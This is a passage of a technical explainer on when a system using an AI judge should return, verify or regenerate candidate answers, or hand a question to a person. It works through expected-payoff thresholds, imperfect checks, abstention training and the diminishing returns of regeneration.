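Under this rule, the improved judge's picks can go straight to users on the easiest mix, where 91% are right, but they need checking on the two harder mixes, where 79% and 45% are right. The old judge's picks on the hardest mix aren't worth checking, because 24% are right.

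Without a stronger check, the system should return a pick only if p is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% here. A check that costs more than 0.75 is never worth using.

Real checks make mistakes too. If this one passes 10% of wrong answers and all right ones, the lower boundary rises from 30% to 46%, because some wrong answers still reach users after the developer has paid for the check. The upper boundary falls only from 90% to 89%. The improved judge's picks on the hardest mix then fall just below the lower boundary.

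Strictness also reduces the number of right answers, by an amount that depends on the system. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) used judges to train models to say "I don't know". In one comparison, a model trained with a larger reward for abstaining was right 50% of the time and wrong 33%. A model trained with a stricter judge instead was right 33% of the time and wrong 4%. The stricter judge was better if a wrong answer did more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one did good. In another comparison, the stricter judge reduced right answers from 69% to 36% and wrong ones from 26% to 3%, so it was better only if a wrong answer did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one did good.

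Regenerating becomes less useful after each rejection, because a rejected set is more likely to come from a hard question. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and 90% of the sets for easy questions contain a correct answer, but only 30% of the sets for hard ones do. Overall, 40% of sets lack a correct answer. If the improved judge has the same error rates on both kinds of question, 79% of its picks from first sets are right. This falls to 73% for picks from a second set, generated after one rejection, and 68% for picks from a third.

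With a perfect check that subtracts 0.3 from the payoff, a second round adds about 0.20 on average, before subtracting anything for generating and judging the new set, and a third adds about 0.16. The system should stop when generating, judging and checking another set would reduce the payoff by more than the new answers would raise it. Without a check, even the second round does more harm than good at L = 3, since 73% is below the required 75%.

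What the system should do after rejecting a set of candidates changes if a person can answer the question instead. If that person finds the right answer 90% of the time, returns nothing otherwise, and costs 0.6 per question, sending them the question is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Another round of generation would bring less than that in this example, so the system should send the question to the person after the first rejection.
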